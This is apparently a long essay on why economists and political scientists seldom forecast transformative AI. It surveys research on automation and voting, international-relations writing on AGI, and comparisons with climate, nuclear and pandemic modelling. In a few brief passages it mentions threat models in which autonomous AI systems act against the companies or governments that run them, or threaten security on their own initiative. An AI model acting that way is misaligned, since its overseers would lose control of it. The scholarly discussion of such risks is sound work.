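Political scientists have studied automation a good deal, mostly through its effects on voters. Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in parts of the United States more exposed to industrial robots. They estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if exposure had not grown in the years before the election. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015 and found that people more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right.

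Evidence is mixed on whether the threat of automation increases support for redistribution. In European surveys from 2002 to 2012, Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda found that workers whose jobs were easier to automate wanted more redistribution. But in Baobao Zhang's survey experiments, telling Americans about the threat of automation hardly changed their policy preferences. Losing a job, or watching colleagues lose theirs, may affect people in ways that reading about automation does not.

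Other researchers study disinformation. Josh Goldstein and colleagues had Americans read propaganda written by the language model GPT-3 and found that it persuaded them nearly as well as articles from real covert campaigns did.

All these studies concern societies in which most adults still work for a living. An unemployed factory worker in Michigan in 2016 lived in a country that needed the labour of some 150 million others, who could still strike, pay taxes and vote for parties that depended on them. The studies are useful for forecasting the politics of the next few years, but they are weak evidence about a state that could do without nearly all its workers.

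### Politics after most work is automated

The boldest recent arguments about how transformative AI could change government have come mainly from outside political science. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researchers Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and others argued that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over those roles, governments would have less reason to respond to what people want, even without a coup or a machine revolt. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a similar argument the same year, comparing AI with oil wealth.

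Think tanks have tried scenario exercises. CFG's *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, and considers their effects on geopolitics and the social contract. RAND (2025) reports on a June 2024 workshop that combined historical cases with backcasting, in which participants start from a desired future and work out how to reach it. These exercises were not designed to produce forecasts that could later be scored, and they did not produce any.

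Parts of the problem are ready for modelling now, starting with state revenue. Suppose that labour receives 60 percent of a country's income and pays tax at 30 percent, while capital receives 40 percent and pays 15 percent. Revenue is then

(0.60 × 30) + (0.40 × 15) = 24 percent of income

If labour's share falls to 10 percent and tax rates stay the same, revenue falls to 16.5 percent of income. If the economy had doubled in the meantime, the government would still collect more money than before, but over four-fifths of it would come from the owners of capital. To keep revenue at 24 percent of income, the government would have to raise the tax on capital to about 23 percent, against the wishes of the people who by then would pay for most of the state.

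IFs already has accounts for government revenue, spending and debt in every country it covers, so its users could repeat this exercise in far more detail. They would have to model employment better, because the version Hughes documented in 2015 did not balance the supply of and demand for workers. Anthropic has published a model that converts assumptions about AI into paths for wages, labour's share and unemployment to 2030. A political scientist could use those paths as inputs, much as Hegre uses population projections.

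Bargaining power is harder to quantify, and oil states are the obvious source of evidence. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to make governments less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no such effect. Even if Ross is right, the comparison is limited. The Gulf monarchies leave most private-sector work to foreigners, but they still need people to run the economy and staff the police, and no government has yet been able to replace both.

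Regime stability is the hardest of the three, because forecasters building a statistical model would have to guess how coups, protests and elections work under conditions that no country has experienced. It would be better to begin with less extreme conditions, such as the lower labour share and more concentrated wealth that the economists in Karger and colleagues' study expected from rapid AI progress. A forecaster could enter these into an existing model of regime change and run it twice, treating income from AI first like wages and then like oil revenue. The difference between the two estimated risks of democratic breakdown would show how much that risk depends on who receives the income.

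## Advanced AI in international-relations research

International-relations scholars study how states compete, fight and cooperate, and they have written about new technologies for decades. Their theories treat technology as a source of state power, as something that favours attack or defence, or as something that armies and economies adopt slowly. In all of these theories, people plan, research and fight, using technology as a tool. The most advanced AI, which these scholars usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI), could do some of that work itself, so the theories are hard to apply to it.

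### Technology as a source of power

A widely used measure of state power is the Composite Index of National Capability, which political scientists have calculated for years back to 1816. It is the average of a country's shares of six world totals:

index = (population + urban population + iron and steel + energy use + military spending + military personnel) / 6

Suppose a country builds data centres whose AI systems do the work of a billion scientists, engineers and officials, and its share of world energy use doubles from 15 to 30 percent. If the other five shares stay the same, its index rises by only 2.5 percentage points (15/6).

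In 2018 the political scientist Michael Beckley proposed a different measure of national power, GDP multiplied by GDP per person, and found that it better predicted who won past wars and disputes. If AI raised a country's GDP tenfold and its population stayed the same, this measure would rise a hundredfold. Past wars can't show which measure would suit a country with AGI.

Both measures also assume that a government can direct its country's resources. But a private company might own the most capable AI systems, and systems that plan and act on their own might not do what the company or the government wants.

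### Attack and defence

In 1978 Robert Jervis explained how technology affects the security dilemma, in which one state arms for its own safety and frightens its neighbours into arming too. The danger is greatest when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI makes telling them apart especially hard because the same software can find flaws in a country's own networks for engineers to repair and in a rival's networks for hackers to exploit.

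It is also hard to say whether AI favours attack. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe showed in 2019 that the answer can depend on how much both sides invest. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability p. The number that the attacker finds and the defender misses is, on average,

10 × p × (1 − p)

This gives 0.9 usable flaws when p is 10 percent, 2.5 when it is 50 percent, and 0.9 again when it is 90 percent. Better AI on both sides would therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. AI that did its own research would complicate this pattern, because it could invent new weapons and countermeasures faster than armies could buy them.

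### Slow adoption

Michael Horowitz argued in 2010 that a military innovation spreads more slowly the more it costs and the more an army has to reorganise to use it. Jeffrey Ding argued in 2024 that great powers rise mainly by spreading broadly useful technologies through their economies, and less by inventing them. Speakers at an October 2025 conference at the University of Pennsylvania applied similar reasoning to AI. Henry and Shattuck (2025) report in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* that the speakers saw the United States ahead in building advanced models and China ahead in putting AI to use. The speakers also expected armed forces to adopt AI slowly and unevenly, as they had adopted tanks and aircraft.

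Slow adoption is a good reason to leave AGI out of a five-year forecast, but a weaker reason to leave it out of a forecast to 2050. If AGI arrived in the 2030s, armies could take ten years to adopt it and still be using it before 2050. AGI might also shorten the delay by doing some of the cognitive work of adoption, such as rewriting old software, training staff and planning a reorganisation. Officials would still have to approve the changes, and those who stood to lose influence would have reason to stall.

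### What IR scholars study

The Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, regularly surveys international-relations scholars. In April and May 2025 it contacted 5,332 of them in the United States and got answers from 726. The poll included questions about the chance of war within ten years but none about AI. On average, the scholars put the chance of a war between the United States and China at 29 percent, and of one between the United States and Russia at 20 percent (Peterson, Powers and Tierney 2025, *TRIP Snap Poll 22 Report*).

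The averages are rough. About half the scholars used a 100-point scale to rate how likely China was to use force against Taiwan within a year, and their average was 30. The others could answer "yes", "no" or "do not know", and only 5 percent said yes.

The poll also asked scholars to choose their main field from a list of twenty that included religion, health and gender, but not technology. More than a quarter chose security. That group probably includes most scholars who study military AI, so the poll cannot be used to count them.

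TRIP's *Snap Polls* page lists 23 short polls between March 2014 and June 2025. Their titles mention the Zika virus and FIFA, but never AI. *Snap Poll 24 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) covers the March 2026 poll, which was about the war with Iran. The polls are about current events, and some may include a question on AI without mentioning it in the title. TRIP also runs longer surveys of IR faculty, but the latest on its *Faculty Surveys* page is from 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

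Nobody appears to have published a count of articles on AI or AGI in the leading IR journals, but there is related evidence on climate change. *Are Scholars Neglecting Climate Change as a Foreign Policy Threat?* (Arnett 2019) uses TRIP's classification of the IR articles in twelve journals since 1980. In 2017 most IR scholars named climate change as one of the three most important foreign-policy issues, yet less than 3 percent of the classified publications specifically studied the environment. The comparison is a little unfair if the publications go back to 1980, when fewer people worried about the climate. Still, it suggests that IR scholars can think a subject very important without many of them studying it.

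### Drones, chips and AGI

IR research on AI mostly concerns systems that exist or soon will. Scholars study how drones spread, whether armies should let weapons choose their own targets, and how well American export controls keep advanced chips from China. At the Pennsylvania conference, speakers recommended more work on specific applications, such as studies of whether officers in some countries trust machines too readily. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, the former US navy secretary called it a strategic error to wait for a "messianic" AGI instead of using the uneven breakthroughs already available.

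International-relations research on advanced AI can draw on evidence such as the war in Ukraine and the chip controls that the United States introduced in 2022. But human commanders direct the drones in Ukraine, choose the aims of the war and plan the campaigns, so the drones' performance is weak evidence about AI that could do the planning.

### Specialists on AGI

The main exception is *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, September 2025), a collection of five papers. Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and RAND commissioned the papers and let the authors define AGI for themselves. In November 2025, Perry World House added several essays, including Weisiger's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Dumbacher's *The Path of Most Resistance* and Lindsay's *AGI Eschatology and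 Security Scatology*.

The contributors disagree widely about when AGI might arrive:

| Author | Arrival of AGI | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Kreps | In 15 to 30 years | The uncertain years before AGI are the most dangerous |
| Brundage | By the end of 2027, for work on computers | Competition makes companies and countries neglect safety |
| Fearon | The argument does not depend on a date | AGI will not let a state conquer a nuclear power |
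| Mueller | Not before the 2030s | Leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than its real progress |
| Weisiger | Not equipped to judge | AGI would give an army only a limited advantage |
| Lindsay | Chance near zero, even by 2041 | Hype about AGI hides more ordinary dangers |

Sarah Kreps uses Jervis's security dilemma to argue that fast, visible progress towards AGI would be safer than slow, secret progress, because states would spend less time guessing what their rivals could do. AGI could then simulate crises for governments, and rivals would be less likely to misread each other if their simulations gave similar results. For this to work, states would have to be quite open and leaders would have to trust the simulations. Kreps concedes that an open state could lose out to a secretive one. James Fearon, in the same collection, thinks it would be very hard to judge the quality of an AI system's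 forecast of a war, because there are no real test data.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the danger. AI companies sometimes used to hold back a new model for many months, but now they often give outside testers only days or weeks. Brundage predicted that AI would be superhuman at almost all coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. That was probably too early, but the mathematical results of 2026 make the prediction for 2027 look less extreme.

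Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that ordinary arms control could work, because military and civilian AI are so similar that inspectors would need access to military and commercial secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for instance by using separate hardware.

Karl Mueller considers how a state could deter attacks on its AI projects. A rival might attack merely because its leaders believe that AGI will bring dominance, so Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential. His argument gives governments a reason to keep dramatic AI scenarios out of their published forecasts even if they take the scenarios seriously.

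Donors to the RAND programme behind the collection include Open Philanthropy and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Both also fund work on AI risk. RAND says donors have no influence on its findings, and the collection includes sceptics.

### Fearon on conquest

Fearon argues that a state with AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one, because it would need either to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons first or to stop every one that the enemy launched. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the enemy has 100 hidden launchers and AGI gives the attacker a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is

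0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37 percent

That leaves a 63 percent chance that at least one launcher survives, assuming the attempts succeed or fail independently. An attacker who got into the enemy's command system might disable all the launchers together, but Fearon answers that the enemy could disconnect that system from outside networks, add decoys or smuggle in weapons beforehand.

Fearon also thinks AGI would probably favour defence in ordinary land wars, since attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors could detect them. The greater danger may come from small groups that use AGI to make biological or chemical weapons.

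Fearon accepts that AGI could bring massive growth and argues only that the growth would not help a country take territory from a nuclear power. This is a strong argument against forecasting that AGI will let one great power conquer another, but it is less relevant to other parts of a forecast for 2050. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and a country with a vastly larger economy could gain influence through trade, loans and other states' dependence on its technology.

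Two RAND researchers had listed five security problems that AGI could cause. Fearon reports having no considered view on one of them, AI systems that threaten global security on their own initiative. Mueller sets aside the possibility that AI starts wars by itself as unlikely in the near term and avoidable. Both therefore mostly discuss AGI as a tool of states, the case their theories handle best.

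### Limits on the battlefield

Weisiger argues that even a perfect strategist would often lose, because enemies learn to be unpredictable. If a general tosses a coin to decide whether to attack on the left or the right, the best possible AI will guess correctly only half the time.

Weisiger gives two reasons why producing more and better weapons might not win a war for AGI: armies in Ukraine have countered each new weapon with measures ranging from jamming to simple nets, and modern firepower destroys equipment so quickly that the supply of replacements would limit an army with AGI. But if AI could run factories and build more machines, as in the economic models of transformative AI, this limit would be much looser. An IR scholar who borrowed those models could reach a different conclusion about the same war.

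Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, are more worried. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they argue that AI threatens to invalidate assumptions behind current American defences, and that the planned weapons programmes cannot by themselves keep the country safe.

### The comparison with cyber weapons

Several of the specialists expect AGI to fall short of predictions, as cyber weapons did. Strategists once feared that a cyberattack could disable a whole society, but Weisiger points out that this has never happened, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to try. Henry and Shattuck report that such parallels suggest AGI hype may give way to "politics and warfare as usual".

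The comparison between AGI and cyber weapons is a useful warning against predictions of a wonder weapon. But cyberattacks have always depended on a limited supply of skilled people, and AGI could remove that limit for attackers and defenders alike. Cyber weapons also never threatened to replace most workers, so their history is little help in forecasting AGI's effects on growth, tax revenue or governments' power over their citizens.

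Dumbacher compares AGI with the internet, radio and automation, "non-kinetic" technologies that do no physical damage by themselves. States have signed binding treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but Dumbacher finds that they have managed non-kinetic technologies only through informal arrangements, and expects the same for AGI. Three cases are not many, and radio is a doubtful one, because a binding treaty sets the international rules on radio frequencies. States accepted those rules because interference harmed everyone, and they might accept binding rules on AGI if accidents began to harm the countries that built it.

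### Lindsay's case against AGI

Lindsay makes the most sweeping attack on the subject, comparing talk of AGI to religious prophecy about the end of the world. The comparison has some basis, since *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, seriously calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy".

Lindsay's first argument is that stories about AGI contradict themselves. In a book on AI, Henry Kissinger and his co-authors predict both order and chaos, and both perfect knowledge and the end of reliable intelligence. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so such a story can support any policy. This is a fair criticism of one book, but forecasters who offer several scenarios are not contradicting themselves, because only one has to come true.

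Lindsay also points out that AI companies and defence contractors profit from exaggeration. That is a good reason to check their claims carefully, though the claims may still be true. The RAND programme's funding is a reason to check its work with similar care.

Lindsay mainly argues that computers do not care about anything, so humans will always have to supply the goals and judgement in war. Even if that is true, AI could do most paid work while people choose its goals. Lindsay also defines AGI as a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas, but AI could be transformative without meeting that definition.

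Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero. Tetlock's studies of expert accuracy give little reason to trust anyone's near-certainty about a forecast 16 years out. The essay is more persuasive about the next few years, when officers who rely too heavily on AI, or a financial crash after disappointing returns, could do real harm without AGI.

### Dafoe's research programme

Some political scientists have worked on AGI and world order for much longer. Allan Dafoe began as a scholar of war and technology and published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* in 2018. It covers how AI may develop, how states and companies will compete over it, and what institutions would govern it well. Its questions include whether AI could upset the balance between great powers and how rivals could avoid a dangerous race.

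Dafoe published the agenda through the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024. The group he led there became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund. Related work appeared in a computer science journal, in *Nature*, and in edited books. But Dafoe's article with Garfinkel on attack and defence appeared in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, so some of the research reached security specialists.

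Dafoe joined the AI company DeepMind in 2021. Like the economists who have left universities, he continued his research, but his move left fewer professors to train doctoral students in the subject.

Dafoe and others may have preferred to write for officials and AI researchers, so this history does not show that leading IR journals rejected such work. Still, a professor who reads only those journals could easily miss it. IR specialists who write about AGI often cite other kinds of publication. Fearon, for example, cites a think-tank report, a long online essay and a strategy paper that its authors posted online for the claim that AI could matter as much as nuclear weapons.

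### Talks between the United States and China

Governments now have practical reasons to want research on advanced AI. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) but signed no agreement on AI (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September they held their first AI dialogue of the year (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*), and then agreed to set up a regular one.

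The White House called its AI dialogue with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, so the name does not show that the dialogue is specifically about superintelligence. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, and the Chinese one uses just "AI". The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In November the presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails". They discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

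Research institutes outside the universities have responded most visibly to this kind of demand. The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign-policy experts how AI would change world order by 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* that the experts disagreed about almost everything except that nobody is prepared to govern the AI that may be coming. In IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected systems similar to AGI within a few years. These respondents may have been unusually interested in AI, but their view is very far from Lindsay's.

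It is too early to see any effect of the May summit in academic journals. If review takes about a year, even an article submitted right after the summit would not appear until mid-2027. Officials preparing for talks also need advice about the next few years, on incident reports, inspections and chips. Providing it could bring more IR scholars to the subject without producing any forecasts for 2050.

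### The Global Trends reports

The National Intelligence Council, which brings together analysis from the US intelligence agencies, has published *Global Trends* about every four years since 1997. Each report describes how the world might look 15 to 20 years later.

The 2021 edition, *Global Trends 2040*, forecast that AI would affect almost every part of life by 2040, and discussed its effects on jobs and war at length. It also listed "runaway AI" among possible threats to human survival, alongside nuclear war and engineered pandemics. But none of its five scenarios for 2040 was about AGI. They ranged from a revival of democracy to a world of separate trading blocs, and the most dramatic began with a global food crisis. The intelligence analysts thus treated AI as many economic forecasters do, by including gradual effects in the main forecast and mentioning the extreme case only briefly.

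In August 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced the closure of the group that wrote the reports, and she criticised its unpublished draft of the next edition as politically biased.

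## Climate change, nuclear war and pandemics: forecasting with little or no precedent

Social scientists have modelled two-sided nuclear war and 3 °C of global warming for decades, although no one has lived through such a war and no modern economy has experienced that much warming. Economists mostly ignored pandemics until 2020, despite their long historical record. A lack of data therefore cannot by itself explain why forecasters leave out transformative AI.

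### The damage term in DICE

William Nordhaus published a paper on controlling carbon dioxide in 1975, when the world had hardly warmed for thirty years. That work led, around 1990, to DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. DICE adds a simple climate model to a standard growth model. Production emits carbon dioxide, which raises the temperature, and the warming reduces output. The model then calculates how much spending on emission cuts would make people best off over time.

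One short formula links the temperature to the economy:

D = α × (ΔT)²

D is the share of world output lost, and ΔT is the warming since pre-industrial times in degrees Celsius. Noy and Noy quote a value of 0.00236 for α, which they call "mysteriously parameterised". At 3 °C of warming, this gives a loss of 0.00236 × 9, or 2.1 percent of output. That single figure includes the effects on harvests, flooding, health and everything else.

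The evidence behind such numbers was thin from the start. In 1994 Nordhaus asked 19 experts how much output the world would lose if it warmed 3 °C by 2090. Their answers ranged from zero to 21 percent, and natural scientists expected far more damage than economists did.

Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, raise α to 0.003467 and still call damages the "thorniest issue" in the field. Their loss at 3 °C has three parts:

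1.62 + 1.00 + 0.50 = 3.12 percent of output

The 1.62 comes from published studies, which generally omit extreme weather, biodiversity loss and social unrest. The 1.00 comes from one study of tipping points, such as thawing permafrost. The 0.50 is a "judgmental adjustment" for whatever else is missing, so about a sixth of the total is the modellers' judgement.

Barrage and Nordhaus also put a "warning label" on using the formula for large temperature increases, because they fitted it to estimates for 1 to 4 °C. At 10 °C of warming, which would make the planet hotter than any human has known, the formula gives a loss of 35 percent of output. If the economy had grown by 2 percent a year for a century, people would still produce 4.7 times as much as today after that loss.

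DICE became a standard model despite this weakness. It extended a growth model that economists already taught, and one researcher could run it on an ordinary computer. Critics could change α and publish the result. It also gave governments an estimate they needed of the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2008 a US appeals court ruled that regulators could not value lower emissions at zero merely because the estimates varied widely. From 2010 federal agencies used three models, including DICE, to price emissions in their rules.

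The model has no comparable term for a break in technology. In Barrage and Nordhaus's formula, growth in total factor productivity slows smoothly from about 1.7 percent a year in 2020 to about 0.9 percent by 2100. They guessed at damage that no study had measured, but not at the effects of transformative AI.

### The climate panel and its scenarios

Climate economists could also rely on a large body of physical science. Governments have paid for weather stations, satellites and supercomputers for decades, and research groups around the world run their climate models on the same emission scenarios so that their results are comparable. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways now supply the economic assumptions for those scenarios.

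Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Hundreds of scientists assess published research for the IPCC, which does none of its own. Governments approve the summaries line by line, which makes it hard for a finance ministry to dismiss the findings later.

The IPCC's main contribution to forecasting was a set of shared assumptions that a modeller could use without defending them from scratch. Climate economics already existed, since Nordhaus's first paper came 13 years before the panel, and economists gained little influence in the IPCC. Noy and Noy write that other researchers thought economists were underestimating the cost of emissions, and that economics came to have only a marginal role in the panel's work on cutting emissions.

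### Weitzman on small probabilities

The economist Martin Weitzman thought that models like DICE left out the most important part of the problem. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, started from the way warming feeds on itself. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C if nothing else changed. But warming also melts ice, for example, and the darker surface then absorbs more sunlight. If f measures the strength of such feedbacks, the eventual warming is

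1.2 / (1 − f)

Weitzman used an estimate that gases escaping from warmer soils add 0.067 to the feedback factor, f. With that addition, warming that would otherwise have been 3 °C becomes 3.6 °C, 7 °C becomes 11.5 °C, and 10 °C becomes 22.6 °C. A small error about feedback therefore matters far more at the top of the range than in the middle.

The growth-accounting formula for long-run growth, g_A / (1 − α), has the same form. If α, capital's share of income, might come close to 100 percent, an economist who is slightly unsure how much work machines will take over should therefore be very unsure about growth.

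Weitzman estimated a 5 percent chance of more than 10 °C of warming within about two centuries, and called such figures "unbelievably crude". They now look too high, because in 2021 the IPCC judged that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely cause between 2 and 5 °C of warming.

Weitzman's main result, the dismal theorem, does not depend on those figures. It applies when the probability of a disaster falls too slowly as the disaster gets worse. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing 1 unit of well-being, a 1 in 100 chance of losing 10, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100, and so on. Each possibility adds 0.1 to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. If the chances were instead 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000, and so on, the total would never exceed 0.12. Economists cannot determine from past experience which pattern is right, because few or no extreme events have occurred.

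A government cannot use an infinite expected loss, so Weitzman put a finite value on preventing the end of civilisation, and his result then depends heavily on that value. Nordhaus objected that Weitzman's theorem holds only under special assumptions, and Weitzman responded in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009).

Weitzman's practical advice is easier to accept than his theorem. He admitted that he did not know how to answer many of the questions the theorem raised, but he rejected the habit of setting small and imprecise probabilities "precisely to 0". Astronomers can justify a very low probability of a huge asteroid hitting the Earth soon because they know enough about orbits and past collisions, but economists have no comparable record for transformative AI.

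Weitzman did mention AI, listing "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen disasters that might be as bad as extreme climate change, but he considered climate change more worrying. The theorem is about losses, so it is relevant to catastrophes that AI might cause and much less so to an economic boom. Extra income matters less to people the richer they are. In DICE's formula for well-being, a fourfold rise in income brings half the gain that infinite income would.

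Noy and Noy complain that economists continued to neglect extreme climate risks. Models such as DICE are poorly suited to events that have not happened repeatedly, and studies of past weather contain little evidence of catastrophes. Papers that did include a catastrophe usually concluded, "rather uselessly" in Noy and Noy's view, that governments should spend more on prevention. The 1 percent loss for tipping points, added to DICE a few months after they wrote, only partly answers the complaint because it is a fixed loss in the central estimate rather than a small chance of catastrophe.

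### Deterrence without a nuclear war

In 1945 only one country had nuclear weapons, so the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki gave little evidence about a war between two nuclear powers. In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie argued that the main purpose of armed forces would from then on be to avert wars. Economists and mathematicians then worked out how threats could prevent war.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won the Nobel prize, argued that a state can make use of a threat it would be mad to carry out deliberately by leaving something to chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disputed city is worth 10 to its defender and a nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000 for each side. Nobody would believe a threat to start a war over the city. But the defender could take a step, such as sending troops to the border, that creates a 0.5 percent chance of a war neither side wants.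 The defender's expected loss is 5, so the step is worthwhile if it saves the city. The attacker's expected loss is also 5, so it should back down if it would gain only 4 by going on.

The US Air Force paid for much of this work as the main sponsor of the research institute RAND, where Schelling spent a year in the late 1950s. In the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues at RAND found that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers at their overseas bases, and the Air Force changed its plans. RAND analysts also studied the hydrogen bomb before its first test in 1952. The Air Force had urgent decisions to make and could not wait for data.

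Nuclear strategists also had little trouble publishing their work. RAND circulated its own reports, many of them secret. The *American Economic Review* published Schelling's "An Essay on Bargaining" in 1956, and his book *The Strategy of Conflict* came out in 1960. Economists like general results, so his abstract theory of threats appealed to them, much as theoretical papers on AI do now.

Deterrence theory is still hard to judge. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the 77 years since have passed without a nuclear war. The chance of avoiding war for that long would be 93 percent if the risk were 0.1 percent a year, and 46 percent if it were 1 percent a year, so the record is only weak evidence that deterrence made war very unlikely.

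Schelling and others explained what would make war more or less likely but did not forecast when it would happen. Their work is a precedent for the Stanford volume, whose contributors assume transformative AI and ask what follows. It is a weaker precedent for putting a probability of transformative AI into a budget forecast.

### Pandemics before and after 2020

Economists had much better data on pandemics. In *Pandonomics*, Peter van Bergeijk counts 32 since 1580 and puts the chance of an influenza pandemic in any decade at 38 percent. One team had estimated the average cost, including the value of lives lost, at $500 billion a year, or about 0.6 percent of world income. Estimates for global warming were similar. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the OECD knew of the risk but left it out of their core forecasts.

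Forecasts omitted pandemics partly because they describe the most likely path. In most years no pandemic begins, so that path contains none, even when the average cost of pandemics is large. But the institutions had not closely studied a path with a pandemic either. Gita Gopinath, then the IMF's chief economist, wrote in April 2020 that "none of us had a meaningful sense of what it would look like".

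Van Bergeijk worked on the Dutch national security strategy in 2018 and 2019, which covered a severe influenza pandemic. Most experts in such exercises assumed that governments would not impose long lockdowns. They understood the disease fairly well but misjudged the political response, and that response caused much of the economic damage.

Political scientists had not done much better. In March 2020, Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, reported an informal count of how often the word "pandemic" had appeared in ten leading journals. Four had never used it. Critics answered that other journals had published plenty of research on pandemics.

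Economists then turned to the pandemic within weeks. Economics Observatory reports that people at every level of the profession set aside their existing projects. *A Literature Review of the Economics of COVID-19* (Brodeur, Bhuyian and colleagues, 2021) counted 265 papers on the pandemic from the National Bureau of Economic Research and 215 from the IZA Institute of Labor Economics by the end of 2020. Over a longer period, *The influence of Covid-19 on publications in economics* (Bürgi and Wohlrabe, 2022) found that 1,446 of 9,463 papers in five series, or 15 percent, were on COVID-19. The monthly number peaked at 174 in May 2020.

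Economists also built a faster way to publish. The Centre for Economic Policy Research, a European network, started *Covid Economics*, whose editors accepted or rejected papers without asking for revisions. Authors received an email from the editor and no referee reports, as VoxEU explained at the time. They could still send the paper to a journal later, so a young economist could take part without giving up the chance of a top-five article. *Economics and economists during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Bütler 2022) reports that *Covid Economics* received almost 1,200 submissions by June 2021 and accepted 511, which appeared online a few days after submission.

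The speed lowered the quality of some of this research. *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)* (Haber, Clarke-Deelder and colleagues, 2021) examined 36 peer-reviewed studies of policies such as stay-at-home orders. Only four passed basic checks on whether they could identify a policy's effect. The most common failure was not accounting for other changes that happened at the same time, which was hard to avoid when governments introduced many policies at once. These were health studies, so economists may have done better or worse. *The Rise of Health Economics* found that papers on pandemics and public health scored higher on citations and novelty than other health economics papers, but those measures don't show whether the findings were correct.

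### Five conditions

The cases differ in five conditions that could make a subject easier to model:

| | Climate change | Nuclear war in the 1950s | COVID-19 in 2020 | Transformative AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed mechanism | Yes for warming, weak for damage | Yes for the weapons, disputed for leaders' behaviour | Yes for infection, weak for behaviour | Disputed |
| Shared scenarios | Yes | Mostly inside government | Partly | Several competing sets |
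| Official demand | Strong | Very strong | Very strong | Growing, mostly about safety and security |
| Publication routes | IPCC and specialist journals | RAND reports and books | *Covid Economics* and working papers | Working papers and an invited volume |
| Visible onset | Slow | Atomic bombs from 1945, no nuclear war | Sudden | Clear in software and mathematics, unclear in productivity |

Pandemics before 2020 are the most informative comparison. The mechanism was known, and historical records and even cost estimates were available, but no forecasting office had to use them. Official demand was strong wherever modelling became routine, and Noy and Noy partly attribute the surge in research in 2020 to policymakers and funding bodies. Three cases cannot prove that demand was the cause, since governments tend to ask for research on dangers that experts already take seriously. Modelling is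 clearly more likely once a danger has visibly begun, but Nordhaus started modelling climate change before that point.

The *International AI Safety Report* is something like the beginnings of an IPCC for transformative AI. Governments agreed to support it after a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. It reviews what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work. It says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

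This is useful to a forecaster, but it stops far short of 2050 and provides no paths for growth, wages or tax revenue. An economist who wants to model AI still has to invent the scenario first, while a climate economist can download numbers for every decade to 2100.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members assess the evidence and report every year. Annual reports suit a fast-moving subject better than the IPCC's cycle of five to seven years. But the panel's mandate excludes military AI, so its reports will be of limited help to scholars who forecast war and the balance of power. The panel also lacks an equivalent of the climate pathways and the IPCC's decades of government approval.

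### Is climate physics too different from AI?

An economist could object that climate change is a poor comparison because scientists understand it much better than they understand AI. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 5 or 6 °C, about twice today's best estimate. The physical laws behind his calculation have not changed since. AI researchers can predict fairly well how a system's errors in predicting text will fall as they add computing power, but not which jobs it will then be able to do.

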